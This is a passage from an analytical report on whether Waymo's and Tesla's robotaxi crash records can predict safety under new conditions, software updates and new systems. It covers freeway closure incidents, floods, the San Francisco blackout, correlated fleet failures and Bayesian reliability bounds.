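Human crash rates also change, though usually slowly. The US death rate per mile was 64% lower in 2024 than in 1976 but about 10% higher than in 2013, so the human injury crash rate could plausibly rise or fall. If Waymo's injury rate stayed at 0.67 per million miles, which is 82% below the human rate, a 10% fall in the human rate would reduce that difference to 80%, and a 10% rise would increase it to 84%. Even if the human injury rate fell by 64%, as the death rate did, it would still be about twice Waymo's.

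Newer cars are one reason the human rate might fall. In the Swiss Re claims study, Waymo's advantage was slightly smaller over drivers of newer cars than over all drivers. This implies that drivers of newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. If the human injury rate fell by 20%, Waymo's rate would be 78% below that. These figures are rough because the study's percentages are rounded, and people with newer cars may also drive differently.

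There is less evidence about changing road layouts. Wang and colleagues found that learning a new city's map removed most failures, so a rebuilt junction could plausibly cause similar trouble on a small scale until the operator updates its map. They also found that incomplete maps left some situations, such as curbside parking, underrepresented in training. But the difference between Boston and Singapore is much larger than a change to one junction, and neither finding measures how roadworks affect crash rates.

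Other road users may also adapt to driverless cars, by cutting in front of them more often or by keeping a greater distance. Both are conjectures, and they would have opposite effects on the crash rate. The simulations described above don't resolve this, because in Wang and colleagues' main tests the same model drove every moving car, so no people could learn to take advantage of a cautious one.

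Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes come to about 0.32 per million miles. If a change in other drivers' behavior doubled that rate, Waymo's overall injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.0 per million miles, still about a quarter of the human benchmark. An analyst could look for such an effect by comparing crashes on the same streets early and late in a city's service. Waymo's archived data would allow a rough comparison, but its software changed over the same period, so it would be hard to tell whether a difference came from people adapting to the cars or from the new software.

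## How have fleets with good records failed in new conditions?

Simulations can isolate one change at a time, but they can't show how a fleet already carrying passengers copes with it. California's regulators have since acted against two operators that claimed to crash less often than people. Cruise lost its permits for driverless cars in October 2023, and Waymo lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026.

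Yoshida recalls in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Cruise ran full-page ads in 2023 with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her underneath it as it pulled over. Cruise had ended its operations by the end of 2024.

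Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but it was dangerous here because the woman was under the car. Collisions like this are so rare that a young fleet's record was unlikely to include one. Cruise's crash count would have gone up by one whether the car pulled over or stayed where it first stopped, so only a measure of severity could reflect the dragging.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

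Waymo had a much longer record. In January 2024, it announced driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix (Waymo, 2024), and in November 2025 it opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) covered the launch. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told Baron that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that Waymo had studied such cases and made sure its cars could handle them. Koopman warned Baron that miles at low speeds might not predict what happens at high speeds.

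Within a year, construction zones and a police maneuver had led to a ban. The table lists the closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported to NHTSA.

| Date (2026) | Place | Waymo cars |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Not broken down | 8 |
| November 9 | Not broken down | 3 |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed the Bay Area incidents on software that failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway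 construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said his car sped up among construction signs and police chased it.

Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents. In May it stopped freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. A software recall formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, which is usually fixed by an update, so the cars can often stay in service. Waymo's update helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to give more remote help to a car that entered one.

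Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the new software by June 29. Holt (2026) reported the return to freeways on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The autumn counts come from two press accounts of Waymo's next recall filing, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. Clubic also reports that the three incidents on November 9 came three days after Waymo had tried to reduce this risk by adjusting where its cars could drive.

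Also on November 6, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were making a traffic break. Officers making a traffic break zigzag slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan was confused the first time he encountered a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind.

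On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems.

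In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesperson dates an incident with three cars to November 5, but the recall filing lists three cars on November 9. These may be two separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, but it did not have a remedy ready yet. The cars were still off the freeways on November 30, according to *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (Planetizen, 2026).

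Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall, and its June filing describes none in the spring. The company says it is working with the DMV to resume freeway service and will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It still provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets.

### Familiar objects at higher speed

Waymo already had experience with construction zones. Waymo (2023) described driving around them day and night in large cities, dealing with cones and handheld signs. By May 2026, its cars were going through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

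At that rate, they would have driven through about 380,000 construction zones between April 11 and May 18. The 13 incidents reported in that period work out to about one per 29,000 zones. But the daily figure doesn't separate freeways from other roads. If 1% of those zones were on freeways, the failure rate there would have been about one in 290.

Speed is one reason to count freeways separately. At 65 mph, roughly the highest speed Waymo planned for its cars, a car covers 95 feet every second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly seven times as long as at 25 mph. A car on a city street can often stop and wait for a remote assistant, but a car going 65 mph would travel 950 feet if the assistant took ten seconds to answer.

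Koopman gave The Verge another explanation, which Clubic repeats. He thinks Waymo's cars have trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, because the company has moved to "end-to-end" software. Such software learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote, and it can misinterpret a familiar object in an unusual setting. This would fit the Bay Area incidents, where the cars drove between cones, but simpler explanations are also possible. Waymo's June filing doesn't discuss how the software learned.

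The earlier record therefore included plenty of cones and closure signs, but far fewer encountered at freeway speed. Traffic breaks, however, rarely happen on surface streets, so city miles would have given Waymo little practice with them. Neither hazard was a complete surprise, since Kreitmann had named construction and police activity before the first public ride.

A crash rate would not have included the closed-lane incidents, because no collisions were reported. Waymo's published comparison also covers only surface streets. Even if all 13 spring incidents had caused injury crashes and Waymo had included them, its rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have gone from 82% to 81%. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling in the same period.

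The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each incident had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row would still end without one about 5% of the time. Including the 13 spring incidents would lower the upper limit on that chance from 24% to about 12%, assuming the incidents were independent, which seems doubtful because seven happened on the same day. Workers on foot would be exposed to any such risk.

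It's hard to tell how much the June update helped. Waymo reported 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but it hasn't published the freeway mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. The June filing also mentions "other events" but doesn't include their number. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and these counts alone can't show whether Waymo's cars do it more often than they do.

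The second recall that Waymo filed on November 19 did involve a collision. On May 8, officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when one of them told it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash count would include this collision, but it would not show that the car stopped following the officer's instruction once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

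### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for a defect it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the cars could slow without stopping for a flooded lane that was possibly impassable. The fault was in how the cars responded after detecting the water, so a test of flood detection alone might have missed it.

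Floods are rare on any given road, and Waymo's public comparison with human drivers doesn't include San Antonio. In 2024 the company already kept its cars out of rain heavier than a set threshold, but a road can stay flooded after the rain has eased. The old record therefore offered little evidence about flooded roads, even though it included driving on many wet ones.

On the day of the incident, Waymo added weather restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. These changes reduce the share of miles driven in floods but do not change the crash rate in a flood. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on May 6.

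Despite the restrictions, more of Waymo's cars drove into flooded areas, and about two weeks after the recall the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. A car that can't be trusted to stop for a flood depends on others to predict where water will collect, which is difficult.

The April incident could not have shown up in an injury rate because the car was empty. The same mistake with a passenger inside could have been fatal. It would then have counted as a single-vehicle crash, the type in which Waymo's record is strongest. That record is good evidence that the cars seldom run off ordinary roads or hit fixed objects, but it has little bearing on how they handle deep water.

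### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described Waymos that stopped at dark traffic lights with hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Yoshida puts the number of stalled cars in the hundreds. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

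The cars had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

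In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, because human drivers also struggle when a large part of a city loses its traffic lights, but it doesn't explain why Waymo's own cars stopped for so long.

Waymo already had experience with individual dark traffic signals. It wrote in 2023 that it had learned from several broken traffic lights at major San Francisco intersections during storms, and by the summer of 2025 it had driven about 100 million driverless miles. But its record included no case of a large fleet meeting hundreds of dark signals at once.

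An invented example shows why experience with single signals is a poor guide. Suppose each car drives for six minutes between dark signals and asks for help at each one. Fifty staff who each take one minute to answer a request can handle 50 requests a minute.

| Cars in the blackout | Cars stopped at any moment | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 43 | 1 minute |
| 600 | 300 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 700 | 14 minutes |

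With 300 cars, the staff can just keep up. With 600, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest make only 50 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can handle. Doubling the fleet multiplies the number of stopped cars by seven, although each car's software and the blackout are the same. On an ordinary day, when a car might meet one dark signal in ten hours, even 1,000 cars would make fewer than two requests a minute. Every stop would last about a minute, so an analyst would see no sign of the problem.

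Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This could shorten the queue for help. In the example, if cars asked for help half as often, 600 of them would wait about a minute each, with 46 stopped at a time. Waymo also planned to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. According to IoT Insider, Waymo acknowledged that the outage had exposed limits in processes it designed when its service was smaller.

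The outage would barely affect a crash rate, because a stationary car that nobody hits doesn't count as a crash. But people can die if blocked streets delay ambulances or fire engines. Koopman told Yoshida that the blackout was a warning of what might happen in the city's next major earthquake.

### Why cars in one fleet fail together

When many cars fail for the same reason, Koopman calls it a common-cause failure. Human drivers react to a strange situation in different ways, so some usually get through, but cars with the same software tend to react alike. They may also share maps, remote staff and a phone network. In each of its spring recall filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. An incident with one car in San Antonio revealed a fault in 3,791 vehicles.

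Suppose an outage affects 1,000 cars, each with a 2% chance of stalling. Koopman uses the same percentage to point out that software which works 98% of the time would still leave about 20 cars in trouble. But the average of 20 doesn't depend on whether the cars fail independently, whereas the scatter around it does. If N cars each fail with probability q, and the correlation between any two cars' failures is ρ, the variance of the number that fail is

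N q (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

The correlation is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical scatter around 20 stalled cars | Independent cars that would give equally precise evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 10 |
| 1 | 140 | 1 |

In the bottom row, all 1,000 cars stall in 2% of outages and none stall in the rest. An operator whose fleet had this fault would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten outages without a stall. A correlation of only 0.01 makes the scatter more than three times as wide as it would be if the cars stalled independently. At that correlation, expanding the fleet from 1,000 cars to 10,000 would increase the evidence from one outage only from the equivalent of 91 independent cars to 99, so the operator would need more outages to learn much more.

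The usual Poisson interval for a crash rate leaves out this correlation. If Waymo's closed-lane incidents on each of the three days in spring had a single cause, the 13 incidents came in groups of 1, 5 and 7. When groups arrive at random, the variance of the total is the Poisson variance multiplied by the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. That factor is 75/13, or about 5.8, so the interval should be about 2.4 times as wide. Three groups are too few to measure this factor well, and cars on the same day may have entered different construction zones for different reasons, but treating the 13 incidents as independent would make their rate look far more certain than it is.

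This is probably a much smaller problem for Waymo's ordinary injury crashes. Most crashes between cars depend on what another driver does at a particular place and time, so one crash has little effect on the chance of another across town. The published intervals may therefore be about right for ordinary driving, but they can't account for a shared failure that hasn't happened yet. If a single event caused 100 injury crashes, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, well above its current interval, though still 72% below the human benchmark.

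Human crashes aren't fully independent either. Black ice or thick fog can cause a pile-up of dozens of cars, so a confidence interval for the human crash rate can also be too narrow. But an operator that installs a bad update everywhere at once can give its whole fleet the same new fault in one night, which doesn't happen to human drivers in different cities.

Shared software also lets a company repair its whole fleet quickly. Waymo restricted all 3,791 recalled cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and in June it updated every driverless car for construction zones in less than two weeks. But an incomplete repair leaves the same fault in every car. The new incidents from October suggest that this happened on the freeways, and NHTSA is investigating whether it also happened after Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025.

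## How much does an old record count for new software or a new system?

Every software repair also creates a version of the car with no driving record yet. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles across all its software and hardware releases, but does not give separate mileage for each.

A recall in December 2025 gives a rough idea of how few miles one software version might have driven. It covered Waymo's software from the release of August 20, 2025 up to but not including the release of November 5, eleven weeks later, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. A version used for all eleven weeks would have driven about 22 million miles, or 8% of the current total.

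Eleven weeks and 22 million miles of driving would be enough to compare a new version with human drivers on injuries. At Waymo's average rate, the version would have about 15 injury crashes, and the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 0.38 to 1.12 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 3.77. But that mileage would often be too little to distinguish the version's injury crash rate from its predecessor's. If the new version had 50% more injury crashes per mile, there would be only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant increase by the end of the eleven weeks. Even if there were no deaths in the 22 million miles, the upper limit on the version's death rate would be about 12 times the human rate.

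Waymo notes that splitting the miles reduces statistical power and that other researchers also pool data. IIHS, for example, often combines several manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems to measure the technology's overall effect. Pooling makes sense for estimating how many crashes Waymo's service has prevented so far. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, by testing each candidate against acceptance criteria.

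### All the old miles, none of them, or some

An assessor who counts all the old miles assumes that the change did not make the system less safe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions that engineers made this kind of assumption when they reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

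An assessor who counts none of the old miles avoids that mistake but discards useful evidence. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this rule too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. The rule would also be impractical for robotaxis. At 2 million miles a week, one software version would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its software far more often.

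The remaining policy is to count some of the old miles. An assessor could let each old mile count as half a new one, but would have trouble defending a half over a tenth. Littlewood and colleagues start instead from something engineers often believe, that the new system is no worse than the existing one. Let X_A be the old system's probability of failure and X_B the new system's. Nobody knows either value exactly, so the assessor states a confidence, φ, in the comparison:

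Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

Regulators already use informal versions of this condition. The US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, and French railway law requires that changes keep safety at least as good as before. But these rules don't specify how much the old record should add to confidence in the new system.

Confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one does little, on its own, to limit the risk. Suppose an old system fails once in 1,000 uses and the assessor is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. In the other 10% of cases the replacement could be worse by any amount, so a cautious calculation assumes it always fails. The expected failure probability is then about 0.10, a hundred times the old one. A few successful tests of the new system rule out such extreme cases. In a similar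 example, where the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, ten successful tests cut the expected failure probability from 0.11 to 0.005.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that assessors who are certain the new system is no worse than the old one can still underestimate its failure probability. This can happen if they start with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one and then update them with new tests. In one example, this seemingly cautious method would put the new system's expected failure probability at about 9 in a million after 100,000 successful tests, but the cautious figure is 26 in a million. The difference arises because the replacement for a very bad system might be moderately bad and still be no worse, and testing takes longer to expose a moderately bad system than a very bad one.

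### How doubt about an update limits the value of old miles

Zhao and colleagues applied the condition to cars in 2020, using conservative Bayesian inference. As in their earlier example, an assessor is 90% confident (θ) that the old version meets a goal, g, of 1% of the human death rate, H. The old version has then driven n_A miles without a death and the new one n_B miles. The lowest confidence that the new version is no deadlier than human drivers is very nearly

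G / (G + S + W)

where each letter stands for one possibility, weighted by how well it fits the evidence:

- G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − g)^(n_A + n_B), if both versions meet the goal.
- S = (1 − θ)(1 − H)^(n_A + n_B), if both are slightly deadlier than human drivers.
- W = (1 − φ)(1 − H)^(n_B), if the old version is almost perfect and the update has made it slightly deadlier than human drivers.

Miles the old version drove without a death reduce S, because a dangerous old version would probably have killed someone. They don't change W, because an almost perfect old version would also have a clean record. Only miles driven by the new version can reduce W.

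The table uses this formula to show how far the new version must drive without a death for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical fleet with as many miles as Waymo's and no deaths.

| Confidence that the update is no worse (φ) | New miles needed after 69 million old miles | New miles needed after 271.3 million old miles |
|---|---|---|
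| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 0 |
| 95% | 73 million | 22 million |
| 90% | 117 million | 88 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 162 million |
| 50% | 303 million | 297 million |

At 99% confidence, a long enough old record can replace new testing entirely. At 80%, having nearly four times as many old miles reduces the new miles needed by less than a tenth. Zhao and colleagues estimate that around 170 million new miles are needed at 80%, but an assessor with no old record and 90% confidence that the new version meets the goal would need only 69 million. The old record seems to increase the miles needed because the formula applies that 90% confidence only to the old version. An assessor who has separate evidence about the new version's design should include that too.

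### The 2026 extension

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the same condition to a change of season. An unchanged car drives in the same city, first in autumn and winter (A) and then in spring and summer (B). Difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of driving in A and 9% in B. Based on these percentages, they set φ at 90% by judgment, as the paper has no formula for converting them into a confidence. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to support the claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in the new season.

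In the paper's example, 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season and none from the old one give a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to about 0.899. The paper estimates that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones, so an old scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. It leaves software updates to future work, so the example doesn't show how much a record is worth after an update.

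The improvement levels off for the reason that W creates in the formula above. Old scenarios can make it unlikely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, but they can't remove the 10% doubt that the new season is harder for it. In fact, Salako and colleagues had already proved a formula for the same three assumptions, and it gives lower confidence than the 2026 figures:

| Old failure-free scenarios, with 200 new ones | Lowest confidence in the claim |
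|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 2,200 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 20,000 | 0.53 |

As the car's safe record in the old season grows, confidence that it will be safe in the new season rises to a peak and then falls. It falls because the assumptions allow for a car that is almost perfect in the old season but slightly too dangerous in the new one. As the record grows, an almost perfect car becomes the best explanation for it, which makes this combination more probable.

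*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this fall in confidence with a stronger condition called unconditional improvement. The assessor must be equally confident that the new situation is no worse whatever the old failure probability turns out to be. More old evidence then never lowers confidence, which rises towards a ceiling. With no new tests, the ceiling is φ, the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse. If φ is 90%, old evidence alone can't make the assessor more than 90% confident that the new system is safe.

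With the numbers in the 2026 example, the ceiling is about 0.915. The reported 0.899 is just below it, so that figure may depend on the stronger condition. This is hard to check because the 2026 paper omits its proof. Its figures are therefore better used as an illustration than as a rate for converting old miles into new ones.

The stronger condition is plausible if the engineers' only change is to add an independent monitor that can stop the car, because the new car should then fail only where the old one would have. The condition is harder to defend for a retrained neural network, because training it on one kind of scene can change how it responds to others. In either case, Salako and colleagues would base φ on history, particularly how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable.

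### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's attempts to make its cars stop properly for school buses are a real test of the belief that an update makes a system safer. Texas and Georgia both require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. On October 17 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

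The school district in Austin documented 19 such violations in the first months of the school year. In one, a Waymo passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. The cars usually detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop, then drove on before the bus's red lights were off or its stop arm was pulled in.

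Waymo finished updating the affected cars on November 17, 2025, and said it believed they now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, all of which already had the update.

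Five of Waymo's 19 illegal school-bus passings in Austin came in November, after the company had assured the school district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports another on December 1. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

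The Austin counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison. If the first 14 incidents happened between August 20 and the end of October, there were about 1.4 a week. The five in November happened within 24 days, or about 1.5 a week. These rates show no improvement, but with only five incidents in the second period, the underlying rate could have more than doubled or fallen by two thirds. Some of the five may also have happened before every car had the update.

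Stronger evidence came a year later, on November 9, 2026, when NHTSA announced a recall query (an investigation into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason for the query, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. If NHTSA's count includes the 14 incidents in Austin from before November 2025, at least 15 must have happened after the remedy.

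Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. At the old Austin rate, there would have been nearly 30 incidents in that city alone. The absence of citations therefore suggests a real improvement, provided that the district and the police were still looking for violations. But a citation requires someone to record the incident and an officer to act on it, so some incidents may have gone uncited.

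An update that leaves a fault in place, as the failed remedy did, can still meet the "no worse" condition, so φ could still be high, but it would be wrong to treat the fault as gone. The August release is a better example of an update that did harm. The recall covers software only from that release onwards, which suggests that the release may have introduced the fault, although Waymo or NHTSA may have chosen the date for another reason.

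The case also shows a limit of using one φ for the whole car. Waymo told NPR that the school bus problem had caused no injuries, so even a large change in how the cars treated buses would not have changed the injury rate. An update could reduce crashes overall and still make the cars more dangerous for children getting off a bus. An assessor would need a separate φ and separate evidence for any hazard this serious and this rare.

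Littlewood and colleagues suggest that programmers fixing a bug are more likely to improve a system than to make it worse, so 50% would be a cautious value for φ. At that value, a car would need about 300 million new miles according to the table for cars, which is more than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a car with no history. A cautious assessor who knows only that Waymo meant to improve its software would therefore gain almost nothing from the old record. For the record to be more useful, Waymo would have to show how often its past updates made the system less safe, including for particular hazards.

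### Tesla's first 380,000 miles

A company with an entirely new system has no old record to reuse. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and later removed the monitors from some of them. On Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles across six cities, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

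By the rule of three, zero events in 380,000 miles gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.9 per million miles. If "notable" means a crash with an injury, that limit is about twice Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. The comparison is rough because the benchmark comes from Waymo's cities. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have a 24% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash, while a fleet with Waymo's rate would have a 78% chance. Tesla's result is therefore about three times as likely at Waymo's rate as at the human rate, which is mild evidence in Tesla's favor. It is almost no evidence about deaths, since the distance is about 0.14% of 275 million miles.

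The word "notable" is a bigger problem than the short distance. Elluswamy said any reported incidents involved others hitting Tesla's stationary cars. Waymo's count and the human benchmark both include crashes that were another driver's fault, so Tesla's zero is comparable with either only if none of the reported incidents caused an injury. A car that stops in an awkward place may also get hit more often, and leaving out such crashes would hide this.

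With an upper limit of 7.9, the record can't establish that cameras are enough for safe driving without the laser sensors and detailed maps that other companies use, although Elluswamy argued that it does. Tesla also can't simply rely on Waymo's record, because its cars have different sensors and software, and nobody has shown that Tesla's are no worse. Strigini similarly points out that regulators can see that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but they still have to decide whether a particular new type will be like the rest or will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

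Tesla's record does have one advantage over Waymo's, because its mileage had been growing by a double-digit percentage every week for months. If the growth was 10% a week, about half of its unsupervised miles came from the latest seven or eight weeks, so the total mostly reflects recent software. At that pace, Tesla would also reach 800,000 miles in less than eight weeks. If it had no injury crashes by then, the upper limit would fall to the human benchmark.

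How fast a new fleet should grow depends on how much further driving its safety record can justify. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding a new system in stages, using the safe operation so far to justify each extension. A simple calculation shows why the stages should be small. Suppose that before any driving we consider every possible incident rate equally likely. After 380,000 miles without an incident, the chance of another 38,000 without one is 91%. The chance of another 3.8 million is only 9%, so the first miles alone give little support for a tenfold expansion.

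### Does a good record prove the release process?

Waymo says it has a process for checking each release before it goes on the road. It also maintains a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its use. For new cities, Waymo argues that good results build confidence in the checking process. That argument could also apply to new software, because every version has to pass the same process.

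This is a better argument than adding up old miles because it gives a reason to treat the record of past versions as evidence about the next one. Waymo's injury rate supports it. That rate is 18% of the human benchmark, so even if versions as bad as human drivers had all the injury crashes, they could have driven at most about 18% of the miles. A process that often approved dangerous software would probably have produced a much higher rate by now.

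But evidence about a process is best counted in releases, and there are far fewer releases than miles. If 60 releases in a row were no worse than the ones before them, the rule of three would put the share of harmful releases below about 5%, which would support a φ of 95%. Supporting a φ of 99% would take about 300 such releases. One harmful release among the 60 would lower the supported φ to about 92%. Waymo's pooled results don't show how many releases were harmful, and the earlier calculation suggests that a single release might not drive enough miles to show whether it was 50% worse than the one before.

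Littlewood and colleagues describe a statistical version of the process argument, in which an assessor treats each system as a product of the same process and uses the older products to estimate how good the next will be. They see two difficulties. The assessor must state prior beliefs about how much quality varies between products, and these beliefs are hard to justify. The old experience must also closely match the new case, as it would if the systems and their surroundings were nearly identical.

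A routine Waymo update on familiar city streets comes close to meeting that requirement. New hardware or a different way of building the software would not, because Waymo would be applying the process to something unlike anything it had approved before. Koopman claims that Waymo has moved to end-to-end software. If he is right, releases from before the move are weaker evidence about those after it.

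The process has also missed faults. It approved software that set off too early from school buses, and then a remedy, but most of the known incidents happened after that remedy. More closed-lane incidents occurred in the autumn after the freeway repairs of June 2026. These faults don't show up in the injury rate, so a low rate can't show that the process catches them. Waymo's record is good evidence that its next release will have few injury crashes on the kinds of streets where its cars already drive. For a hazard that its crash data don't capture, the better guide is how often Waymo's earlier fixes for it worked the first time.

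## What can be learned from tests and monitoring that past miles cannot show?

Engineers can check whether a fix works without waiting for results from traffic. On a test track or in a simulator, they can expose a car to the same hazard a hundred times, even if the car has never met that hazard on the road. This gives them a failure rate for the hazard, for example 20 collisions in 100 dangerous cut-ins. To turn that into a crash rate for real roads, they also need to know how often drivers cut in like that.

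### Making danger common, then correcting for it

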